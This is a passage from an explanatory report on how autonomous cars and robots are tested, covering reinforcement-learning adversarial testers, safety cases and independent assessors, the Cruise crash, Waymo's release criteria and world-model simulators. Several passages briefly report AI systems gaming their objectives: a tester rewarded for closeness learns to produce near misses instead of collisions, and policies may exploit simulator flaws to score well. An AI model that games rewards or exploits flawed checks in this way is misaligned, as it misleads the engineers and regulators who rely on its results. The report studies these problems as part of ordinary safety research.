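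Feng and his colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with the results of their own simulation of ordinary traffic. That simulation might differ from real traffic. If human drivers cut in more often than they do in the recordings, the AI tester will reach the same wrong estimate as the simulation in less time.

### A real car among virtual traffic

The researchers then moved from simulation to a real car. They fitted a Lincoln sedan with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and drove it on two closed tracks in Michigan: a four-kilometre highway loop in Ypsilanti, and imitation city streets at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor. The tracks had no other traffic. Instead, a traffic simulator created virtual vehicles around the car and continually matched their positions to the car's. The car braked and steered in response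 to these vehicles, and could "crash" into them without damaging anything.

This design tests a real car's software, brakes and steering in situations too dangerous to stage with human drivers. It is a weaker test of the car's sensors, because a virtual vehicle reflects no light or radar. If a test gave the software the correct position and type of every virtual vehicle, it would have the same weakness as Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, which assumed ideal sensors.

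Based on simulations and track tests, the researchers claimed that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reported a thousandfold saving in its headline but a 99.99 percent, or ten-thousandfold, reduction in test miles in its opening paragraph. Both figures are within the claimed range, but neither would necessarily apply to another car or another kind of road. Even Tsinghua University's own article about the work leaves open how far national testing authorities will accept such tests in place of real driving.

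### Comparisons with random testing

An AI tester takes time to build and train, so it is only worth using if it does better than a program that picks its moves at random. It clearly did in Lee's aircraft encounters, but the evidence from driving software is mixed.

In 2023, Fitash Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, their reinforcement-learning tester, found more failures than random testing did. They tested TransFuser, then the top-ranked driving software on a public leaderboard, in a detailed simulator called CARLA. MORLOT controlled a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and the weather, and searched for ways to make TransFuser break any of six requirements, such as staying in lane, obeying traffic rules and not hitting the pedestrian.

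Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that the original comparison had been unfair to the random tester. In many collisions, the simulator's sensors registered contact although the calculated distance between the two objects never reached zero. A setting in the code counted these collisions for MORLOT but not for the random tester. When they were counted for both, the difference disappeared. The table shows the average number of failures each tester found in four hours.

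| Route | MORLOT | Random, counted the same way | Random, as first counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT had learned almost nothing. It kept a table of how well each move had worked in each situation, but it defined a situation by the exact values of 19 variables, including positions, speeds and the height of the sun. The same situation therefore hardly ever recurred, and MORLOT could not use what it had recorded. Its reward also led it to spend much of its time trying to make TransFuser hit traffic lights and signs, which neither tester ever managed.

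Giamattei and colleagues then improved the tester by replacing the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and giving the tester the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle ahead. The new tester caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route.

The reason was the partial credit for near misses. The network earned points at every step for bringing the two vehicles closer together, and on the left turn it learned to keep them close without a collision. The random tester's vehicle mostly went straight, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped in TransFuser's path, where TransFuser ran into it. Partial credit can help a tester find its first collision, but it can also train the tester to produce near misses instead of collisions.

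These results complicate Corso's claim that engineers can have more confidence in a system the longer the algorithms search without finding a failure. That is only true if the tester is good at finding failures and the simulator recognises them. The random tester seemed to find about one failure in four hours on the right-turn route, but it had caused five. An engineer who relied on the first count would have been much too confident in TransFuser, however long the search went on. A company that reports an unsuccessful search should therefore also report how many known faults the same tester can find, which it could check by planting faults in a copy of the software.

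Two of the researchers behind the replication also worked on *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, which had a more favourable result. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella trained one car to cause collisions with another on a simulated two-lane highway, and it caused significantly more collisions than a random driver. The task was much simpler than MORLOT's. It involved only two vehicles, each with a position and a speed, and the attacking car chose among five moves once a second. Reinforcement learning seems to help when the tester has a clear goal and few choices, but the left-turn result shows how a poor reward can make it perform worse than chance.

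Doreste and colleagues also rewarded the attacking car for driving well, so that it would not cause collisions that nobody could avoid. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) addresses the same problem with recordings of human driving. It argues that recent testers overemphasized collisions and ignored whether the other vehicles behaved naturally. It proposes a separate reward for imitating the recorded driving, which should usually count for more than the reward for causing danger.

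In Doreste's experiment, the researchers then trained the tested car against its attacker until the attacker could no longer hit it. Feng likewise hopes that testing and training will support each other. Retraining can make a car safer, but the car may still be vulnerable to a different attacker. To find out how safe it has become, developers need a tester that played no part in the training.

### Language models that write scenarios

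The testers described so far choose moves within a scene that people have set up. Some researchers now use language models to write the scene. An engineer describes a situation in ordinary words, or supplies a crash report, and the model turns it into instructions for a simulator. For example, the model could use an account of the Santa Monica crash to write a scene with a school, a double-parked SUV and a child hidden behind it, and then produce hundreds of versions with different speeds and distances. An adaptive stress tester could search each version for the child's most likely path to a collision with the car.

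Having a language model write test scenes could help find dangers that engineers forget to include, which no search within a fixed scene can find. But a scene does not show how often it happens on real roads. If the model estimates that a child runs out from behind a parked car once in 10,000 school runs, that number is a guess unless traffic data support it, and an error in it would carry through the weights into the crash rate. The model may also write impossible scenes, or many versions of the same well-known accident. Researchers can check for this by giving a language model and a random scene generator the same simulator time, counting collisions in the same way for both, and comparing how many different faults each one finds.

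A fairer test of whether a language model can identify hazards would use a hazard that nobody had yet written about. If asked to list the hazards of night driving in Tempe, a model would probably mention a person crossing away from a crosswalk, but accounts of the Uber crash are almost certainly in the training data of models trained since 2018.

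## The view that safety needs an independent argument, not only tests

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have long doubted that test results alone can establish safety. They want a developer to write down why it believes a system is safe, in enough detail for an outsider to find any mistakes, and they treat tests as part of the evidence. They would welcome an AI tester that finds more failures, but would still want to know what it could have missed.

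### What more testing cannot establish

Tests cover only the situations that a person or program has put in them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes failures on real roads. One robotaxi drove into the back of a jointed bus because it was tracking the front half and ignoring the back half. Others dragged downed power lines along a street or got stuck in wet concrete. A group of robotaxis stopped because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the local phone network. Engineers can now write a test for each of these cases, but an AI tester would have found the bus crash beforehand only if its simulator included jointed buses.

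Very low failure rates are hard to confirm by testing, even in situations that everyone has thought of. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written in the early 1990s, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy continuously would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

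Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to plot how a program's failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extend the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first bug was removed and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for the flight, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, which engineers could test in 16 days. But flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

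Car safety is easier to test. At an average of 30 mph, Americans drive about 3 million hours per road death, so a car can cause deaths about 3,000 times as often as Butler and Finelli's software is allowed to fail and still be as safe as human drivers. A large fleet can drive far enough to measure that rate, but only once it is on the road. The limit on testing therefore matters most when a company is deciding whether to release its first cars.

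Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that others kept crediting them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they wrote that other doubts then become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether its outputs are correct (an AI judge is one kind of oracle).

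These doubts can outweigh the measured risk. Suppose simulated tests put a delivery robot's chance of injuring someone at one in 10 million trips, but there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator has a flaw that hides a true rate of one in 10,000. Allowing for both possibilities, the chance of an injury on the next trip is about one in 900,000, or 11 times the measured figure. More simulations could lower the measured figure, but the total would stay above one in a million until somebody checked the simulator against other evidence.

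Safety engineers also worry that the developer usually chooses, runs and reports the tests. In slides for a talk, Koopman (2024) listed the lack of any required independent technical oversight among the ethical problems of robotaxis, and urged companies to state their release criteria in advance. A company that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. Honest testers also make mistakes, as Giamattei and colleagues showed when they repeated the MORLOT study's experiment and found that a setting had hidden most of the random tester's collisions.

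### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

These engineers ask for a document called a safety case. For example, the makers of the pharmacist's delivery robot might claim that it poses no unreasonable risk to people when it carries medicines along pavements within two kilometres of the shop, in any weather except snow. That claim is too broad to test directly, so they break it into smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
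|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it touches anyone | 3,000 staged crossings on a test course, and an AI tester's search in a simulator | No test included a person lying on the ground |
| It does not travel in snow | A forecast check before each trip | Snow can start during a trip |
| It does not block the pavement for long | Records of staff collecting stalled robots within 20 minutes | A phone network failure could stall every robot at once |
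| Its makers will learn of hazards that they missed | Six months of public reports from a trial | The trial ran from April to September |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these rows to the main claim. In this case, the argument is that the engineers looked for every way the robot could hurt or obstruct people, and that the smaller claims cover them all. A critic could accept all the evidence and still dispute this reasoning, for instance by pointing out that no row deals with a battery fire.

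The makers can respond to a doubt by laying a dummy on the test course, or by narrowing their claim and keeping the robot inside when forecasters expect snow within two hours. If they cannot run a winter trial before launch, they can record the gap and start with a few closely watched robots.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety cases for automated vehicles, recommends setting risk limits at two levels. One limit applies to the system's overall record, such as injuries per million trips, and others apply to particular situations, such as a toddler stepping out of a doorway. Developers would have to show that the system meets both kinds of limit and keeps meeting them in use. They would also have to give reasons to believe that situations nobody has identified will not push the risk over a limit.

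### UL 4600 and the independent assessor

UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, centres on the safety case. Koopman and Widen compare it with ISO 26262, an older standard for all road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers injuries caused by malfunctions, and carmakers who use it usually judge each hazard separately. UL 4600 also covers damage to property, animals and the environment, and strongly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle. It also lists many unusual conditions for developers to consider, which should help them catch situations they would otherwise miss.

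However, UL 4600 lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. It defines a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and acceptable means whatever the safety case has established as sufficient. Koopman and Widen note that whoever writes the case must define "safe" and then show that the vehicle meets the definition. A company could choose a weak definition and meet it.

An independent assessor can object to that. The assessor's job is to ask whether the definition is good enough, look for doubts the argument leaves out, and check whether the evidence supports each claim. For the delivery robot, that might mean reading the raw trial records instead of the makers' summary, or asking how the 20-minute collection time was calculated. An assessor whom the developer pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, so independence depends on the terms of the job as well as the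 person.

### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should crash less often than human drivers, but he considers this a minimum. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that all American cars become autonomous tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by cars speeding through red lights. He doubts that anyone would call these cars safe, even though the average has improved enormously. He uses the term "risk hot spots" for harm that follows a recognisable pattern, especially when it falls on vulnerable people.

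Averages can also make the software look safer than it is because of other equipment on the vehicle. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a fleet that has 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary cars only because all its vehicles have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving one of the same vehicles would be safer than the software. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis estimating that early users of one driver-assistance feature had 11 percent more crashes with it on than off, although their cars still seemed much safer than the national average.

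Regulators have not fully dealt with the problem. UN and EU rules for automated driving use human performance as the baseline, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

Koopman would replace the single average with several conditions, all of which a fleet must meet. It should crash no more often than comparable human drivers and add no substantial risk for any identifiable group. It should also obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to, and have no known defect that would justify a recall. He sees no reason to demand perfection from a fleet that meets all these conditions.

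This rule could lead to more deaths. If a fleet halved deaths overall but made cycling substantially more dangerous, Koopman's conditions would rule it out until its makers fixed the problem. Slotkin would count the additional deaths in the meantime against the delay. Koopman can answer that cyclists never agreed to extra risk for passengers' benefit. But much of his case is a prediction about what the public will accept, which he supports mainly with invented examples. His real examples, such as robotaxis blocking fire engines and passing stopped school buses, show that hot spots exist but not how much harm they do.

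### The Cruise crash

The 2023 crash that ended Cruise's driverless service is the best-documented case of a failure that went beyond the software. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, described the crash in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). On the evening of 2 October, a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

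The DMV concluded that the taxi increased the risk of further injury, and may have caused it, by pulling away after it had already run the woman over. The DMV did not specify in its order how much of the harm came from each stage.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV, the footage they saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The officials learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate a driverless service on the grounds that its vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise also lost its permit for driverless testing, but *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirmed that it could still test with a safety driver.

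Cruise disputed the DMV's account. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown officials the complete video several times. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the firm found transmission problems had interfered with the video and Cruise's staff had not described the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid another $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports.

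The law firm's review was not an independent assessment of safety. The firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as Smith (2024) pointed out. The report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', and it did not cover the safety of the cars.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical failure. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car tracked the pedestrian correctly before the collision but then misclassified it as a side impact, which led the car to pull over. Electrek (2024) reports that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

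### What a better test could have caught

A better test could have caught the second movement. Engineers could have had a car hit a dummy on a closed track, left the dummy under the car and watched what the car did next. A simulation might also have worked if it had reproduced what the sensors registered with a person under the car. But either test would have had to continue after the crash. Adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues designed it, ends each run at the collision, so it would have stopped before the second movement.

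It is less clear whether any test could have prevented the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Carrier Management (2024), but Koopman and Widen think more defensive driving might have avoided it. They also reject the idea that the dragging was a freak event, arguing that no driver, human or computer, should move off before locating an injured pedestrian.

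A safety case might have revealed a conflict between two reasonable aims. Cities want a robotaxi that has crashed to clear the road, because stopped cars block fire engines. They also want it to stay still if someone is underneath. An engineer who had to defend both aims in one document would have had a good chance of noticing that the software needed a way to tell whether someone was under the car. But the people writing the safety case could also have forgotten to ask what happens after a crash.

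Unlike any driving test, an assessor with direct access to the car's recordings could have caught the incomplete disclosure, provided that Cruise could not choose the clips and the assessor had to report to the regulator.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Developers can combine tests with an argument, and Waymo has published the most detailed account of how it does so. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. Six concern how the car drives: whether it avoids collisions that others start, how often it is likely to crash, whether it stops improperly or gets stranded, whether it obeys traffic laws, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how it handles situations that could cause severe injuries. The other six concern engineering and management: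 hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks that the system meets its requirements, the investigation of software bugs, the tracking of unresolved risks, and monitoring after release.

Several criteria depend on simulation. Waymo tests collision avoidance by simulating conflicts that other road users start and comparing its car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) adds a check on how the scenarios should change when operating conditions change. Waymo predicts the crash rate by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they might have turned out. It also tracks how often its engineers discover new kinds of high-injury scenario. A falling rate suggests that fewer remain unknown, though it could also mean that the engineers keep looking in the same places.

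The specialists in charge of each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as a limit on mileage or a gradual introduction city by city. This lets Waymo act on incomplete evidence without exposing the whole fleet to the same mistake. In a separate safety case, people who do not run the tests explain and challenge the whole process. This separation is meant to reduce confirmation bias, and another reviewer checks their work for bias.

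All these people work for the company. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo sets its own targets before each evaluation, as Koopman recommends, but outsiders cannot see how strict those targets are or whether a release met them.

Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how to combine the results. At Waymo, the board weighs all twelve criteria together, and a single failed criterion seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Koopman would not let strength in one area excuse a failure in another. Waymo's approach is more flexible, but outsiders can check a list of pass-or-fail conditions more easily than an overall judgement.

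During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions, even though the company had published its criterion on improper stops seven months earlier. This doesn't prove that the review failed, since the target may have allowed for rare stoppages. But a target set as an average rate would miss a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

### Objections to safety cases

A developer writes a safety case to win approval, so it has a reason to present the evidence favourably. A long, well-organised document can also make a weak argument look sound. Supporters reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, which a test pass alone does not. But critics can challenge those claims only if they can read them. If a safety case is confidential and only the company's own staff have reviewed it, the public has little more than the company's word that the system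 is safe.

Good assessors may also be hard to find. Someone who challenged Waymo's safety case would need to understand machine learning, statistics and vehicle engineering, and should not depend on Waymo or its competitors for work. If few people qualify, assessments will either cause long delays or become superficial.

In Kalra and Groves' model, delay leads to more deaths. Strict standards may also protect established companies. In August 2026, a Waymo executive argued that better AI offers no shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios noted in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with years of testing behind it. Waymo could benefit from these standards and still be right that safety requires them.

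There is also little evidence that the engineers' methods work. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that standards recommend stricter practices for more critical software, but that hardly anyone had collected data on whether those practices improve the results. The same criticism applies to safety cases. To answer it, researchers would have to compare the later safety records of systems whose safety cases passed an independent assessment with those of similar systems that were not independently assessed.

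### What AI testers should be allowed to do

Both sides accept using AI testers to find faults. When a tester reports that the delivery robot runs into people lying on the ground, engineers can check the failure without having to trust the tester. They can replay the run and repeat it with a dummy on a real pavement.

Feng and colleagues disagree more with Littlewood and Strigini about using AI tests as evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues would use their tester to estimate a crash rate, whereas Littlewood and Strigini would first ask how far to trust the simulator and the oracle. A search that finds nothing is harder to check than one that finds a fault, since there is no failure to replay. A safety case could include a search that found nothing, along with the tester's score on planted faults and evidence that the simulator resembles real streets.

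Neither side makes a good case for letting an AI tester certify a system, and Corso doubted that the tools he surveyed could justify it. Littlewood and Strigini see a political obstacle as well as a technical one. When nobody can show that a system meets a very strict requirement, they want society to decide openly whether to accept a weaker one or keep the system out of use. An AI tester might estimate that the delivery robots will injure one person a year in a town, but the town would still have to decide whether to accept that risk.

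## Whether simulated tests agree with the real world

An AI tester can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. Suppose the pharmacist's delivery robot slides on wet leaves and sometimes knocks people over. If the simulator gives leaves the same grip as dry pavement, the tester could search for a year without finding the fault. The tester might also find failures that exist only in the simulator. If the simulated kerbs are too high, the robot may keep tipping over at them. Engineers would discover the kerb mistake as soon as they tested the robot on a real kerb, but nothing would prompt them to check the simulated grip on leaves.

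Kochenderfer, who helped to stress-test ACAS X, warns in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) that engineers who rely on an unrealistic model may grossly underestimate or overestimate a system's safety. Feng and colleagues put a real car among virtual traffic, so they did not have to simulate its brakes and tyres, but their results still depend on how realistic the virtual traffic was.

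### Simulators that generate what the sensors detect

Engineers have usually built simulators by hand, from 3D models and rules of physics. They can also reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive, but the images break down if the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. A newer kind of simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on huge numbers of videos to predict how scenes change. It takes the latest sensor data and the vehicle's next action, such as braking, and generates what the cameras and lidar would record next. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.) The driving software responds to the generated data, and its response goes back into the simulator. Because each generated moment is the starting point for the next, small errors can build up.

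In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model. The company adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that generates interactive 3D scenes, and trained it to produce lidar data as well as images. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or request snow in plain language. They can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

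According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Waymo says that its internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date". Outsiders cannot check this claim because they have not seen the benchmarks, and Waymo gave no accuracy figures. Some scenes would be hard for Waymo to check too. For example, if its cars have never encountered an elephant, it has no recording to compare with the simulated encounter. Waymo could still test the method on a rare event that its cars have recorded, by leaving those recordings out of the training data and seeing how closely the simulator reproduces them.

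Philip Koopman told Axios that using synthetic data to design robotaxis amounts to "AI talking to AI", and asked where the ground truth was. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, said that only testing can show whether world models are good enough, and that companies do too little of it. Waymo responded by pointing to its safety record. That record is good evidence of how safe its cars are, but weaker evidence of how well its simulator matches the real world, because the cars' software also learned from years of real driving.

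### Waabi's paired tests

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, has a simulator called Waabi World. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that a simulator is realistic if the same software drives the same way in it as on the road, whatever the images look like. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, March 2025) reported a realism score of 99.7 percent for Waabi World.

To calculate it, Waabi takes a moment from a real truck's journey and recreates the road, weather and surrounding vehicles in the simulator. The same version of the driving software then drives a virtual truck from that moment, and Waabi measures how far its path departs from the real one. The formula is

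realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that Waabi compares many thousands of snippets, each about 20 seconds long. Urtasun explained the score by saying that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres.

Comparing each road journey with its simulated counterpart is a stricter test than comparing totals. A truck might brake hard equally often on the road and in simulation, but brake for scraps of tyre on the road and for imaginary pedestrians in simulation. The totals would agree, but comparing the journeys would show the truck braking in different places.

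An average of 99.7 percent could still include serious mismatches. Perhaps 997 runs in 1,000 matched perfectly and the other three scored zero, and those three might be the ones in which the real truck nearly crashed. The published formula also does not separate errors along the lane from sideways errors, although the direction matters. If an error of 10 centimetres in every 30 metres kept growing at that rate, a truck travelling at 30 metres per second would be two metres out of place after 20 seconds. That would make little difference along an empty lane, but a sideways error of that size could put the truck in someone else's path.

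Waabi ran and scored the tests itself. Urtasun's post did not give the number of tests, a margin of error or the results of any outside check. Its five examples scored between 99.0 and 99.8 percent and all show lane changes or merging traffic. Urtasun called the 99.7 percent result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, called it strong but said that its significance was unclear without technical details. The result is reasonable evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary highway driving for short periods. That evidence does not extend to a truck's response to a mattress flying off another vehicle, which Waabi can include in a paired test only if it has happened to a real truck.

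### Testing robots in generated video

Robots that handle objects provide more evidence, because researchers can let them fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone. But real-world tests of a robot's policy, the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

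In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to simulate a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated run started from images of the real scene and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers also ran more than 1,600 real trials.

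The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, but their success rates were lower in simulation than in reality. The researchers then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and made the same changes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, although the simulated rates were again too low.

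The researchers also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The researchers set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This supports using generated video to find faults, but it does not show how many the simulator missed. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos, so some of the simulated failures could be false.

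### Good rankings and wrong failure rates

Researchers often measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when simulated success rates rise in a straight line with real ones. Many also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each policy, they look at the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, take the largest real difference in success, and average the results:

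MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|.

Here n is the number of policies and R is a policy's real success rate. Only pairs in the wrong order count, so a perfect ranking gives zero.

Neither measure shows whether the success rates are right. Suppose that two simulators test the same three policies.

| | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 30% | 62% |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 40% | 73% |
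| Policy 3 | 80% | 50% | 72% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.07 |
| Average error | | 30 points | 4.3 points |

An engineer choosing the best of the three policies should use simulator A, which ranks them correctly. A hospital deciding whether policy 3 is good enough would do better with simulator B, because policy 3 fails half the time in simulator A but only one time in five in reality.

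Later studies also report simulated rankings close to real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) ranks eight policies in a video simulator in nearly the same order as RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots, and the agreement improved with more trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each compared with real robots over the same 90 sessions. These figures are excellent, but the test was easier than Google's in one respect, because the simulator received each policy's actions as a sequence and the policy did not have to react to generated images that might be wrong. An AI model, GPT-5, judged which generated videos showed success, and its mistakes could have hidden or added to the simulator's.

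Some simulators underestimate real success rates, and others overestimate them. Google's simulator made tasks look too hard. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which used 20 starting positions for each of four tasks, simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look too easy, though that study had only five real runs for each combination of policy and task. Engineers therefore cannot apply the same correction to every simulator's results.

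Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their simulator underestimated success when a policy's actions resembled those in the training data and overestimated it when they did not. They compared the success rates with those from another simulator, not with real robots. If the same pattern holds for real robots, a policy would look better than it is in the unfamiliar situations that an AI tester is supposed to explore.

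Part of the reason may be that generated video tends to show a task being completed even when the robot has failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes simulators that showed failed grasps as successes. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The overall bias was only 0.4 points, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports an average error of 2.8 points and ranked all eight policies correctly. A rival simulator underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Both studies checked the generated video against a conventional simulator, so neither shows how well it would match a real robot.

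Ma and colleagues compared seven video simulators to find out what makes some more useful than others, using 324,000 short generated segments from a public competition. They joined 20 to 30 segments at a time into complete runs, and people scored how well these matched real ones. Following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than producing realistic images. A simulator with realistic images could still show a robot lifting a cup that the real robot would have missed.

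Even an error of 2.8 percentage points is large for a safety test. If one care robot drops a patient in one of every 50 lifts and another in one of every 50,000, their failure rates differ by only about two points, so a simulator with that error could not reliably tell them apart. The robot studies mostly involve policies that fail often, but anyone approving a robot for use around people needs to measure rare failures.

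Good agreement between simulated and real tests may not hold for new policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that agreement depends on the policies tested. A simulator that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that encounters new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Choosing whichever policy scores best in a simulator makes this more likely, because a policy that exploits a flaw will tend to score well.

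### Correcting simulated results with real trials

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if researchers measure its error. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 92 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. Researchers also choose 100 situations at random and try each one both in the simulator and on the real robot, which succeeds in 93 of the simulated trials and 85 of the real ones. On these pairs, the simulator was too optimistic by eight points. Subtracting eight from 92 gives a corrected estimate of 84 percent. In general,

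corrected estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the pairs. Suppose ten pairs disagreed, with the robot succeeding only in simulation in nine and only in reality in one. The corrected estimate would then have a 95 percent range of about 78 to 90 percent. A million more simulated runs would hardly change this range, but 400 pairs with the same proportion of disagreements would narrow it to about 81 to 87 percent.

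The 100 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 85 percent, with a range of about 78 to 92. The simulator therefore helped about as much as 35 more real trials would have. But if 20 pairs had disagreed, 14 in one direction and 6 in the other, the corrected estimate would still be 84 percent, with a range of about 75 to 93. That range is wider than the one from the real trials alone, so the researchers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

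Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this kind of correction on a real robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator and 60 paired trials. In two experiments, simulated and real scores correlated moderately well, at 0.59 and 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. In a third, the correlation was close to zero and the method didn't reduce the number of real trials. In one test they ran up to 50,000 extra simulations, but the benefit levelled off within the first 5,000.

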